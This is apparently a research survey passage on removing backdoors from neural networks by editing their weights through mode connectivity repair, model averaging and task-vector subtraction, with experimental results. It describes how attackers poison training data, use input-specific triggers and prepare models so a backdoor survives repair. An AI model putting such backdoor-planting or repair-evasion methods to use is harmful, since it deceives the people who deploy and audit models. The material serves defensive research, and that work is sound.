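# Repairing Backdoored Neural Networks in Weight Space: Mode Connectivity, Model Merging and Task-Vector Subtraction

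## Backdoors, weight space and low-loss paths

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker implants in a neural network. The network handles ordinary inputs normally, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it gives an answer the attacker chose. Backdoors are a risk because many users download a network that somebody else trained or pay an outside firm to train one, and a backdoored network looks normal on any test that leaves out the trigger.

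Some repairs directly change the network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, so that it loses the backdoor but keeps its ordinary accuracy. These repairs draw on research into the geometry of training, especially the 2018 discovery that separately trained networks are connected by paths of almost equally good networks.

### A poisoned image classifier

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, built a simple backdoor using CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. They picked 10% of the training images at random, placed a white block near the bottom right corner of each, and relabelled them all as class 1, whatever they showed. A network trained on this mixture learns to recognise the ten classes and also to predict class 1 whenever the white block appears. The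 block is the trigger, and class 1 is the target label. This attack requires access only to the training data. Other attackers control the training run or edit the weights afterwards.

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the network classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which it gives the attacker's chosen output. When computing the ASR, testers normally exclude inputs that already belong to the target class, because a correct answer there would count as a success for the attacker. Zhao and colleagues trained two VGG networks on the poisoned data and measured ASRs of 99.9% and 98%. Clean accuracy was 85% and 87%, against 88% for an untampered network, so a user who tried only ordinary pictures would have seen just a slightly weak classifier.

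*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, adds robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the network assigns to their true class. ASR and robust accuracy add up to at most 100%, and the remainder is the share of triggered inputs that received some other wrong label. If a repaired network labels every truck with a white block as a frog, the attack has failed, but the network still misclassifies those trucks.

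### Why a clean model has a non-zero ASR

A network trained without poisoned images will still misclassify some triggered images as the target class, because it makes mistakes. If an untampered CIFAR-10 classifier had a 12% error rate and its errors fell evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would assign about 1.3% of the images from other classes to class 1, with or without the white block. Zhao and colleagues measured ASRs between 0.3% and 3.2% for VGG networks trained from scratch on only small clean sets, although the clean accuracy of these networks was at most 50%.

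In text, a clean model's ASR can be far higher, since a trigger may change what a sentence means. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, tested a clean model against five text attacks. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, the clean model's ASR was 3.8% when the trigger was an inserted sentence and 16.8% when the attacker paraphrased the review to fit a fixed syntactic template. It reached 41.4% for BITE, whose triggers are words already associated with one label. Having only two classes also raises the ASR, because every error on a triggered input then counts as a success for the attacker. On AG News, which sorts news into four topics, the clean model's average ASR over the five attacks was only 2.1%.

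Arora and colleagues treat the clean model's ASR as an approximate lower bound for any defence. Some defences go below it. One that filters out suspicious inputs reduced the ASR of a rare-word attack on SST-2 to 0.0%, compared with 8.6% for the clean model. But a weight-space repair aims to restore an ordinary classifier, so the clean model's ASR is the sensible lower bound for it. That bound varies by attack, so an ASR of 40% after repair would be a failure against the white block but a complete success against BITE.

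### What the defender has

The defender usually has the trained weights but doesn't know how they were trained. Wu and colleagues call defence in this setting post-training defence, and most such methods also need a small set of clean examples. Zhao and colleagues gave their defender between 50 and 2,500 clean images. In *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025), Peng, Yang and colleagues assume that the defender has a small fraction of clean training samples and can rerun the original training procedure. Arora and colleagues use no clean data and rely instead on other models of the same architecture from public repositories, though some of these models may have backdoors too.

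In all these cases the defender does not know the trigger. A defender who knew it could stamp it on correctly labelled images and train the network to ignore it. Researchers can report both clean accuracy and ASR because they planted the backdoor themselves, but a real defender, without the trigger, can measure only clean accuracy and must choose all the method's settings without seeing the ASR.

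### Weight space, basins and barriers

Weight space has one dimension for each parameter, so each point in it is a complete network. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) uses a VGG-16 network with 14.7 million parameters, so its weight space has 14.7 million dimensions. The loss measures how wrong a network's outputs are on some set of data. If the loss at each point is treated as a height, training moves downhill.

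The weights of a backdoored network give low loss both on clean data and on triggered inputs paired with the attacker's label. A repair must find weights that keep the first loss low and make the second high. The defender can use clean data to measure the first loss but not the second.

The simplest path between two networks W₁ and W₂ is the straight line αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, with α running from 0 to 1. Frankle and colleagues define the barrier on this line as the highest error along it minus the average error of the two ends, and they count anything under two percentage points as no barrier. A loss barrier is the same difference measured in loss. A loss basin is a low-loss region without such barriers. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) formally define a basin as a convex set in which the loss hardly varies and beyond which it rises. A convex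 set contains the straight line between any two of its points. They require straight lines because curved low-loss paths connect practically any two trained networks, so allowing curves would put them all in one basin.

### The discovery of low-loss curves

Two groups found those curves independently in 2018. Until then, researchers usually pictured trained networks in isolated valleys of the loss surface, and the high loss along straight lines between networks seemed to confirm this. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of networks from different random starting weights. Halfway along the line between two VGG-16 networks, the test error on CIFAR-10 reached 90%, the same as guessing among ten classes. The group then fixed the two endpoints and trained a bend point between them until networks sampled along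 the path had low loss. One bend was enough to keep training loss and test error nearly constant along the whole path.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, adapted a method from molecular physics. They placed a chain of intermediate networks between two solutions and moved each one toward lower loss, at right angles to the chain, until the path settled. For deep networks, the test error along the path rose by at most 0.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 on the hundred-class CIFAR-100. Shallow, narrow networks did worse, with a rise of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10 for the smallest one. This fits the group's explanation that a large network has spare capacity, so when some parameters change, others can compensate.

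Networks along such a curve behave differently from one another, even though their accuracy holds steady. Garipov and colleagues found that the combined predictions of one end and a network 40% of the way along were already as accurate as those of the two ends. Clean accuracy does not measure backdoor behaviour, so a backdoor could plausibly disappear somewhere along the path, though the 2018 results do not guarantee it.

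The existence of these curves is called mode connectivity, where a "mode" is a low-loss solution. Linear mode connectivity is a much stronger property, which requires the loss to stay low along the straight line between two modes. The VGG-16 pairs showed mode connectivity but clearly not linear mode connectivity.

### Why fine-tuned models can often be averaged

The average of two networks is the midpoint of the straight line between them, so averaging works only when the line has no high barrier. Frankle and colleagues studied when barriers appear by training two copies of one network on the same data in different random orders. In all but the smallest network they tried, error on the line between the copies rose to the level of random guessing, even though the copies started from identical weights. The barrier vanished when the copies were trained as one network for a while before separating.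 This shared period was 3% of the run for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and 20% for a ResNet-50 on the much larger ImageNet.

Pretraining amounts to a very long period of shared training. Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned copies of an ImageNet network on other image collections, including chest X-rays and sketches, and found no barrier between copies. Networks trained from scratch on the same collections had barriers between them, even when they started from the same random weights. They were also farther apart in weight space. On one collection of photographs, two networks trained from scratch ended up 815 units apart, compared with 193 for two fine-tuned networks. Independent networks are also harder to average because of permutation invariance. The order of a layer's neurons is arbitrary, so an average may blend neurons with unrelated functions.

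Model merging combines several models of one architecture into a single set of weights, taking advantage of the shared basin. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the image-and-text model CLIP on ImageNet 72 times with different settings. The plain average of all 72 models scored 79.97%, slightly below the best single model at 80.38%. A selective average, which added a model only if this did not lower accuracy on held-out data, scored 81.03%. They suggest that selection helps because fine-tuning at a high learning rate can move a model into another basin.

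Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model are not always connected by a straight low-loss path. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) found large loss barriers between some pairs of text classifiers that were fine-tuned from the same BERT language model and differed only in random seed. The models fell into clusters, and on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, one cluster relied on shared words while the other was sensitive to syntax. Averaging models with a common ancestor is still likely to work, but the defender should test the result.

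### Task vectors and LoRA adapters

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave a name to the change that fine-tuning makes. A task vector τ is the fine-tuned weights minus the pretrained weights, parameter by parameter. Adding it back to the pretrained model at full strength restores the fine-tuned model, and a scaling factor λ makes the change stronger or weaker: θ_new = θ + λτ. The general merged model, as in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025), is the pretrained model plus a weighted sum of task vectors. A plain average of n models from one base is the case in which every weight equals 1/n:

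(θ₁ + … + θₙ)/n = θ_pre + (τ₁ + … + τₙ)/n

If only one of the n models is backdoored, averaging scales the weight changes from its fine-tuning, including the backdoor, by 1/n. The weight changes behind each model's useful skills shrink by the same factor, yet merged models often keep those skills. The experiments in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) partly explain why. When two task vectors are added to one model, its internal features are approximately the sum of the features that each vector produces alone. It remained unclear why the summed features should work for both tasks.

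Subtracting a task vector can reduce the behaviour it was trained on. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, then subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size had almost no effect, so the vector's direction mattered as well as its size. However, toxicity is easier to target than a backdoor because the researchers had examples of the behaviour they wanted to remove.

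Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by training far fewer parameters. The trainer freezes a weight matrix W, learns two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product to W, giving W + BA. B and A together form the adapter. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the adapter has 65,536 parameters instead of 16.8 million. People can share it as a small separate file, which can contain a backdoor. The product BA is the task vector for that matrix.

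### Three ways to move the weights

In mode connectivity repair (MCR), the method of Zhao and colleagues, the defender uses clean data to train a low-loss curve between two models and keeps a network from partway along it. Because the curve can bend, the two models need not share a basin.

Arora and colleagues instead take the arithmetic mean of the weights of the suspect model and its merge partners, the other models being combined. They call this weight averaging (WAG). It requires no training, but the partners must be close enough in weight space for the mean to be a working network.

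The remaining option is to move away from an estimated direction, as in the toxicity experiment. The ideal direction is the backdoor vector, which is the backdoored weights minus the weights of the corresponding clean model. A defender who had that clean model would not need a repair, so the defender has to estimate the direction without it.

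## Repair by training a clean-data path between two tampered models

Mode connectivity repair starts with two networks of the same architecture, trains a curve between them in weight space on clean data, and keeps one network on that curve as the repaired model. Zhao and colleagues assume the defender suspects that both original networks were tampered with. Pin-Yu Chen, a member of the group, explained in TechTalks' *Adversarial AI* (2020) that the defender needs no knowledge of the attack beyond the suspicion that someone tampered with the model.

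### Training the curve

The curve and the training procedure come from Garipov and colleagues. The two suspect networks, w₁ and w₂, stay fixed, and only the bend between them, a complete set of weights θ, changes during training. For every t between 0 and 1, a quadratic Bézier curve then defines a network:

φ_θ(t) = (1 − t)² w₁ + 2t(1 − t) θ + t² w₂

The curve starts at w₁ when t = 0 and ends at w₂ when t = 1. It bends towards θ but doesn't normally pass through it. At t = 1/2, the network's weights are one quarter w₁, one half θ and one quarter w₂.

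Training looks for the θ that minimises the expected loss of a network drawn at random from the curve:

L(θ) = E_{t∼U(0,1)} [ℓ(φ_θ(t))]

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy loss on the clean images, and U(0,1) means every value of t is equally likely. Ideally the average would give equal weight to equal lengths of curve, but Garipov and colleagues could not compute the gradient of that version for a Bézier curve. They found that the two averages were very similar on the curves they built.

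Training starts with θ at the midpoint between w₁ and w₂, so the curve is initially a straight line. At each step, the defender picks a random t, mixes w₁, θ and w₂ in the proportions for that t, runs a batch of clean images through the resulting network, and computes how the loss would change with each of its weights. Multiplying this gradient by 2t(1 − t), the share of θ in the mixture, gives the gradient for θ, which the defender uses to move θ a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. An epoch (one pass through the data) usually takes less than 50% longer than in ordinary training.

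Networks with batch normalisation rescale signals using averages collected during training. A network taken from the curve has no such averages of its own, so the defender computes them with an extra pass over the data.

### How a network near one end can lose the backdoor

For VGG networks on CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues kept the network at t = 0.1:

φ_θ(0.1) = 0.81 w₁ + 0.18 θ + 0.01 w₂

It seems odd that a network made mostly of w₁ should lose the backdoor of w₁. A different form of the same curve, which Peng and colleagues use, makes it easier to see how far the weights have moved. If δ is the displacement of the trained bend from the midpoint between w₁ and w₂, then

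φ_θ(t) = (1 − t) w₁ + t w₂ + 2t(1 − t) δ

At t = 0.1, the network is a blend of 90% w₁ and 10% w₂, plus 0.18δ. The blend alone moves it a tenth of the way from w₁ to w₂. In one experiment by Garipov and colleagues, two independently trained VGG-16 networks were 50 units apart, so a tenth of the way would be 5 units. The bend's displacement from the midpoint, δ, can also be large. They trained two paths between the same pair of networks, each made of two straight segments, and the bends ended up 29.6 units apart. Both bends had started at the midpoint, so at least one must have moved 14.8 units or more.

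Moves of this size can noticeably change a network's predictions. Garipov and colleagues saved copies of a 164-layer ResNet about 7 units apart during one training run on CIFAR-100. Two copies from the same run disagreed on 14.6% of test images, compared with 20.0% for two independently trained networks. On a curve between two ResNet-164 networks, combining an endpoint's predictions with those of a network on the curve began to reduce the error when the latter was at about t = 0.1.

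This explains only why behaviour can change so near the end of the curve. The backdoor probably disappears while accuracy survives because of the training data. Whenever t falls near 0.1, training adjusts θ so that the network there classifies clean images correctly. If the move away from w₁ disrupts ordinary classification, training on clean images corrects this. It does not restore the backdoor, because no image in the defender's set links the white block to class 1.

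The experiments don't isolate this mechanism. Measuring the ASR on the straight line at t = 0.1, before θ has moved, would separate the effect of blending from the effect of training. The middle of the curve probably matters too, because θ makes up half of the network at t = 0.5 but only 18% at t = 0.1. A gradient of the same size therefore moves θ more near the middle, and the networks near the ends move with it.

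### The 2020 experiments

Zhao and colleagues trained a 16-layer VGG and a 26-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house-number digits. In each setting, they trained two networks on the same data, 10% of it poisoned with the white block. They took the defender's 50 to 2,500 clean images from the original test set. They then trained each curve for 100 epochs and tested the result on 5,000 other test images.

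These networks are small by current standards, and the trigger is conspicuous. Peng and colleagues later found that the repair fails against many other attacks.

For comparison, the group first connected two untampered VGG networks. Accuracy along the curve dropped at most 5 percentage points below that of the endpoints with 2,500 clean images, and at most 10 points with 1,000. Accuracy was usually lowest near the middle of the curve, which gives the defender a reason to choose a network near one end.

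When both VGG endpoints had the backdoor, the ASR fell from nearly 100% at the ends to nearly 0% at t = 0.1 and t = 0.9, and most networks in between also resisted the trigger. Results were similar for an attack in which the attacker's label depends on the image's true class, and for the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset. Except very near the ends, the error rate on triggered images, measured against their true labels, followed the same trend as the error rate on clean images, so the repaired networks were again recognising the object despite the white block.

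The group compared path repair with four simpler methods:

- fine-tuning a backdoored network on the clean images;
- pruning, which removed whole filters amounting to about 60% of the VGG's parameters or 20% of the ResNet's, followed by retraining on the clean images;
- training a new network from scratch on the clean images;
- adding random noise to the weights of a backdoored network.

All methods that involved training ran for 100 epochs. The table gives clean accuracy and then ASR. The noise method uses none of the defender's images, so its results do not depend on how many images the defender has; the ranges cover the two endpoints.

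| Method | CIFAR-10, VGG, 2,500 images | CIFAR-10, VGG, 50 images | SVHN, ResNet, 2,500 images | SVHN, ResNet, 250 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path repair | 88% / 1.1% | 63% / 2.5% | 96% / 2.5% | 89% / 4.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 84% / 1.5% | 46% / 2.8% | 96% / 14% | 89% / 63% |
| Pruning and retraining | 88% / 43% | 81% / 82% | 96% / 80% | 91% / 92% |
| Training from scratch | 50% / 0.4% | 20% / 2.1% | 87% / 3% | 34% / 2.2% |
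| Random noise | 21–24% / 91–97% | 21–24% / 91–97% | 11–13% / 42–51% | 11–13% / 42–51% |

Path repair is the only method in the table with a low ASR and good clean accuracy in both SVHN settings. With 250 images, fine-tuning reached the same clean accuracy but left an ASR of 63%, compared with 4.3% for path repair. A defender without the trigger could not have told the two networks apart by clean accuracy.

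Pruning shows even more clearly that a model can have high clean accuracy and still be backdoored. With 50 CIFAR-10 images, it kept 81% clean accuracy, 18 points more than path repair, but the attack success rate was 82%. Training from scratch avoids the backdoor but gives low clean accuracy, because a few thousand images are too few to train a good CIFAR-10 classifier.

Path repair also weakens when data are scarce. With 50 images, the attack success rate after repair was 16% for the SVHN ResNet and 22% for the SVHN VGG, still far below the 60% and 61% that remained after fine-tuning.

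Parts of the backdoor may also remain in a network with a low ASR. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) took networks that other repair methods had brought to a low ASR and tuned them for five epochs on 1,000 images, a few of them poisoned. The backdoors quickly returned, whereas clean networks tuned the same way did not acquire one so easily. The study did not include path repair, and Zhao and colleagues ran no comparable test.

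### Where fine-tuning is nearly as good

The advantage over fine-tuning is much smaller for the VGG on CIFAR-10. With 1,000 clean images, path repair reached 83% clean accuracy and 0.8% ASR, and fine-tuning reached 82% and 0.9%. With 500 and 250 images, fine-tuning had the lower ASR, but its clean accuracy was 2 or 3 points below that of path repair. Path repair had a large advantage only with 50 images, where its clean accuracy was 17 points higher. For this network and trigger, ordinary training on clean images removes most of the backdoor, and path repair mainly helps by preserving accuracy.

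The trade-off was different for the ResNet on CIFAR-10. With 2,500 images, the methods were again close. The path had 87% clean accuracy and 0.6% ASR, and fine-tuning had 85% and 0.7%. With 1,000 images or fewer, fine-tuning had higher clean accuracy but removed less of the backdoor. At 250 images, it had 83% clean accuracy and 20% ASR, compared with 77% and 2.3% for the path.

Fine-tuning also depends heavily on the learning rate, the size of the training steps. For the CIFAR-10 VGG, a rate of 0.05 lowered the ASR quickly but could reduce accuracy a lot. With 1,000 images, a rate of 0.01 gave higher clean accuracy than path repair but left an ASR of about 40%. A defender who chose the learning rate by clean accuracy would therefore have kept much of the backdoor.

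A low learning rate might also explain the poor results of pruning. The pruned VGG was retrained for 100 epochs on the same 2,500 images as the fine-tuned one, but its ASR was 43%, compared with 1.5% for the fine-tuned model. Its high clean accuracy and high ASR resemble the results of gentle fine-tuning, so the difference may be due more to the retraining settings than to pruning.

Path repair was less sensitive to the learning rate. The group trained ten curves for the CIFAR-10 ResNet at each data size, with random starting points and learning rates of 0.005, 0.01 or 0.02. With 2,500 images, the average ASR at four positions along the curve was between 0.8% and 1.2%, with a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point. Average clean accuracy at those positions ranged from 79% to 87%, so in this setting a poor choice of position t would have lowered accuracy without bringing back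 the backdoor.

Even so, the reported results use a different t for different networks: 0.1 for the VGG on CIFAR-10, 0.2 for the ResNet on both datasets, and 0.7 for the VGG on SVHN. At t = 0.7 the network is 9% w₁, 42% θ and 49% w₂, so it is much farther from its nearest endpoint than the network at t = 0.1. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the best t varies with the dataset and the model. Their figures show what a well-chosen t can achieve, because they could measure the ASR along each curve, which a real defender could not do.

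### One tampered network, or two with different histories

A defender with only one suspect network can fine-tune it to make the second endpoint. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored CIFAR-10 VGG on 2,000 clean images for 100 epochs, then trained a curve between the original and the fine-tuned copy. When they used 250 images to train the curve, the ASR fell to zero by t = 0.25.

This is weak evidence for the path, because the trigger no longer worked on the fine-tuned copy, so the defender already had a repaired network at t = 1. The path could still be useful if it contained a more accurate network without the backdoor, but clean accuracy at t = 0.25 was lower than at the fine-tuned end. The original and its copy may also share a loss basin, and Peng and colleagues later showed a case in which the backdoor survived along the path between two such networks.

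Zhao and colleagues also connected two networks with different poisoning rates, 30% for one and 10% for the other. The ASR again fell quickly away from the ends of the path. This test matters because a defender who downloads two models has no reason to expect identical training sets. But it varied only the amount of poison, and two unrelated attackers would probably use different triggers and target labels.

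The group also tested path repair against error injection, an attack that uses no trigger. The attacker edits the weights directly so that the network misclassifies a few chosen images, here four. Path repair at t = 0.1 corrected all four in every setting, even with 50 clean images. Fine-tuning also corrected all four on the CIFAR-10 VGG but sometimes left one elsewhere, so injected errors seem easier to remove than backdoors. The path's main advantage was again clean accuracy, at 92% for the CIFAR-10 VGG with 2,500 images, compared with 88% after fine-tuning.

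### An attacker who expects the repair

An attacker who knows about path repair could try to prepare the endpoints in advance. Zhao and colleagues simulated this on the CIFAR-10 VGG. Their attacker first trained two backdoored networks, then trained a curve between them on poisoned data. This second stage adjusted both the endpoints and the weights that define the curve between them, to keep the backdoor working along the whole path. The ASR was above 95% at every point. The attacker then released only the two endpoints.

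The defender used clean images to train a new curve between the two tampered models. Most networks on the curve between t = 0.25 and t = 0.75 no longer had the backdoor. At t = 0.27, training with 2,500 images gave 90% clean accuracy and a 3.8% attack success rate (ASR). Training with 50 images gave 75% clean accuracy and a 5.6% ASR.

The attacker's preparation reduced the safe part of the curve from about 80% of its range to about half. Against the ordinary attack, most networks between t = 0.1 and t = 0.9 had been safe. A defender who had adopted t = 0.1 after those earlier results would have been using a network outside the range that the group reported as repaired against the prepared attack.

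The attack fails in the middle of the path because the attacker controls w₁ and w₂ but not θ. Many low-loss curves connect the same two networks, and nothing in the defender's training favors the attacker's curve. In this experiment, one curve between the released endpoints kept the backdoor throughout and another lost it over much of its length, though both had low loss on clean images. Low clean loss therefore does not guarantee a repair, because the result depends on which curve the training finds.

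Fine-tuning withstood the same attack almost as well. With 2,500 images it reached 88% clean accuracy and 4.1% ASR, and with 250 images its ASR was 3.9%, slightly below the path's 4.2%. The test therefore does not show that the path resists an informed attacker better than fine-tuning does, and it covers only one attack strategy. A stronger attacker could simulate the defender's training on similar clean images and adjust the endpoints until the backdoor survived. The defender's images are private in this scenario, but CIFAR-10 is public, and an attacker who poisons a training set usually has many clean images from the same source.

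### Two explanations for the repair

In one of two analyses of why the method works, Zhao and colleagues made 1,000 noisy copies of a backdoored network by adding random numbers to its weights. The copies had low clean accuracy and a high ASR. The researchers conclude that random changes to the weights are unlikely to produce a network with high accuracy and no backdoor, and that the repair depends on following a particular path.

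The noise was very large, however, because the group set its standard deviation to the absolute difference between the two endpoints. If they did so parameter by parameter, the noise typically moves a network as far from w₁ as w₂ is, but in a random direction. For endpoints 50 units apart, the noise would move the weights about 50 units, while the straight blend at t = 0.1 moves them 5. It isn't surprising that such a large random change ruins a classifier. The experiment gives little evidence about small random moves, or about small random moves followed by training on clean images, which would be a closer comparison with path repair.

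The high ASR of the noisy networks is also hard to interpret. A damaged network that assigned almost every image to class 1 would have an ASR near 100% even if the white block had no effect on its predictions. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are equally common, would be close to 10%. The noisy VGG networks had clean accuracies of 21% to 24%, low enough that they may have had a similar bias toward class 1. Counting how often they predicted class 1 on images without the block would show whether they did.

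The noise experiment shows that a long random move in weight space does not repair the network. This doesn't prove that the path is necessary, because fine-tuning without a path, from the same starting point, also reaches accurate networks with a low ASR.

The other analysis compares input gradients, which describe how a network's loss would change if each pixel of an image changed slightly. If two networks have the same loss and similar input gradients on an image, they should respond similarly to small changes in it. The group measured the distance between two gradients as m = |s − 1|/2, where s is their cosine similarity, so m is 0 when they point the same way, 0.5 when they are at right angles and 1 when they are opposite. They then compared networks along the curve with the more similar endpoint.

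The gradients of the networks on the curve stayed closer to those of the endpoints on clean images than on triggered ones. This agrees with the measured accuracies, which also show that these networks classify clean images much as the endpoints do but classify triggered images differently.

The argument does not fully explain the repair, though, because it assumes that the loss on each image is constant along the curve. That is roughly true of clean images, because the training keeps their loss low. But if the repair works, the loss on triggered images must change as the backdoor disappears, rising when measured against the attacker's label and falling when measured against the true label. The assumption therefore fails for the images whose changed behaviour the analysis is meant to explain. The gradient comparison is useful as another measurement of the change, but it does not show what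 in the training causes it.

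## Attacks that survived path repair in later tests

Between 2020 and 2025, other groups tried path repair on backdoors that Zhao and colleagues had not tested, and many of those backdoors survived. Most of these groups also obtained the curve's endpoints differently, so it is hard to tell whether the new attacks or the new endpoints caused the failures.

### A different trigger for every image

The white block looks the same on every image. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, instead used a generator, a second network that draws a separate trigger for each image. They trained the generator and the classifier together, so their attacker must control the training run. In about 10% of training cases, they added the image's own trigger and used the attacker's label. In another 10%, they added a trigger drawn for a different image and kept the true label. On CIFAR-10,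 the ASR was 99.3%, and the classifier correctly labelled 88.2% of images that carried another image's trigger.

Nguyen and Tran then ran path repair with small sets of clean images. Along the curve, they measured the error rate on clean images and the share of triggered images on which the attack failed. A good repair makes the first low and the second high, but the gap between them peaked at only 20 percentage points, at t = 0.5 with 2,500 images. For the VGG that Zhao and colleagues repaired with 2,500 images, the same gap was about 87 points. Nguyen and Tran do not say how they obtained the curve's second endpoint.

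### The same network at both ends

In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) compared path repair with other defences against six attacks on a small WideResNet. They tested five attacks on CIFAR-10 and the sixth, Refool, on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. The defender had 5% of the clean training data, which for CIFAR-10 is 2,500 images, the size of the largest set Zhao and colleagues used. For path repair, Li, Lyu and colleagues kept the network at t = 0.3. The table gives the ASR after each repair. Without a defence, the ASR was between 95% and 100%.

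| Attack | Trigger | Fine-tuning | Path, same network at both ends | Path, fine-tuned copy at one end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | small checkerboard in a corner | 17.2% | 4.7% | 6.0% |
| Trojan | small square computed from the network itself | 71.8% | 41.3% | 53.3% |
| Blend | faint random noise over the whole image | 36.6% | 64.3% | 70.7% |
| Clean-label | corner grid on distorted images that keep their true labels | 75.1% | 33.0% | 42.7% |
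| SIG | faint wave pattern over the whole image | 9.2% | 1.6% | 7.3% |
| Refool | a reflection, as if in window glass | 14.4% | 8.8% | 11.0% |

When both ends of the path were the same network, path repair did better than fine-tuning on average, but it left three of the six backdoors working on about a third or more of triggered images. It did much worse than fine-tuning against Blend.

Using one network twice changes what the method does. If both endpoints are w, the curve becomes

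φ_θ(t) = w + 2t(1 − t)(θ − w)

This curve is a straight line from w halfway to θ and back. Training starts with θ at the midpoint of the endpoints. Both endpoints here are w, so every network on the curve is at first the backdoored network, and only training on clean images can change it. In the original design, by contrast, the network at t = 0.3 starts as a blend of 70% of one network and 30% of another. The test by Li and colleagues is therefore closer to an unusual form of fine-tuning than to the original design.

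They also tried a fine-tuned copy as the second endpoint, and the attack success rate rose for all six attacks. They concluded that different endpoints could not improve path repair, but they did not test the original design, which used two separately trained networks.

Increasing the data to 20% of the clean training set let path repair remove all six backdoors almost completely, while fine-tuning still left an ASR about 10 points higher. Li and colleagues suspect that complicated noise in a trigger makes the path harder to train. That seems doubtful, because the path is trained on images without triggers. The table doesn't fit the idea well either, since SIG's trigger covers the whole image and its backdoor was almost removed, while the backdoor from Trojan's small square survived.

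### Other tasks and a separately trained endpoint

*Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking* (2022) contains the clearest later test of separately trained endpoints. Its attack targets trackers, which are networks that follow an object through a video, and makes them lose the object when the trigger appears. To test path repair, the paper trained a second backdoored tracker from different random starting weights and took the network at t = 0.5 on the path between the two. Tracking precision on triggered videos was 25.5% with no clean data, 17.3% with 5% and 22.1% with 10%, so the repair did not restore it. Precision on ordinary videos stayed between 82% and 84%. Training the endpoints separately is therefore not enough for a repair, at least in tracking, where the backdoor disrupts the output instead of steering it to one label.

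Two more image attacks partly withstood path repair. *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (2022) describes a backdoor that dataset owners can plant to show that someone trained on their data. It causes misclassification without a fixed target label. Fine-tuning alone failed to remove it, and the paper suggests that path repair struggled because it includes a fine-tuning stage. In *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (2023), the trigger is an attribute of the pictured subject, such as a hairstyle. The ASR stayed above 15% in many cases when path repair used a fine-tuned copy as the second endpoint, 10% clean data and t = 0.2.

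### Eight attacks on three architectures

Peng and colleagues ran the widest set of tests, again with 5% of the clean training data. They counted a repair as successful if the ASR fell below 15%. The table shows the ASR after path repair on CIFAR-10, where the attacker had poisoned 5% of the training images. Before repair, the ASR was at least 85% in every case.

| Attack | Trigger | PreAct-ResNet18 | VGG19-BN | Inception-v3 |
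|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | small patch | 7.6% | 55.2% | 70.2% |
| Blended | faint picture laid over the image | 99.0% | 96.6% | 91.6% |
| LF | smooth, low-frequency pattern over the image | 97.3% | 1.0% | 22.2% |
| SSBA | near-invisible pattern, different for each image | 92.1% | 81.8% | 62.7% |
| Input-aware | the generated triggers of Nguyen and Tran | 95.5% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| WaNet | slight warping of the image | 20.8% | 2.5% | 5.4% |
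| LC | patch on distorted images that keep their true labels | 99.9% | 100% | 96.6% |
| SIG | faint wave pattern | 95.8% | 99.9% | 92.0% |

On PreAct-ResNet18, path repair succeeded only against BadNets. Clean accuracy was between 92% and 93% after every repair, so it did not reveal the failures.

Results on the other two architectures make it hard to call any trigger resistant or fragile in general. The input-aware backdoor survived almost intact on PreAct-ResNet18, which Nguyen and Tran had also used, but nearly vanished on the other two. The patch trigger showed the opposite pattern. Only Blended, LC and SIG kept an ASR above 90% on all three architectures.

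On ImageNet100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, even the BadNets patch survived repair. With a ResNet-50, its ASR was still 99.7% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and 99.9% at 1%. The low poisoning rate alone doesn't explain this, because the ASR of the same attack at 1% on CIFAR-10 fell to 18.1%. In one case repair strengthened the backdoor, raising the ASR of LC at 1% poisoning from 33.0% to 76.8%.

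Peng and colleagues also tested image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features for other classifiers to use. The encoders were trained with SimCLR, which uses no labels and teaches an encoder to give similar features to two altered versions of the same picture. Before repair, the BadEncoder attack had an ASR of about 99% on classifiers built from these features. After path repair, the ASR was below 8% for classifiers of everyday objects or traffic signs. For house numbers, it was still 65.6% with an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and 34.2% with one trained on ImageNet. The attacker had prepared a separate encoder for each task, so the difference may come from the encoders rather than the tasks.

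The repair failed on CLIP. CLIP's original training data are not public, so the defender used MS-COCO, a set of about 120,000 captioned images. The attack success rate stayed between 96.6% and 99.9% on all five tasks, both when a classifier was trained on CLIP's features and when CLIP matched images directly to text labels.

### When both endpoints share a basin

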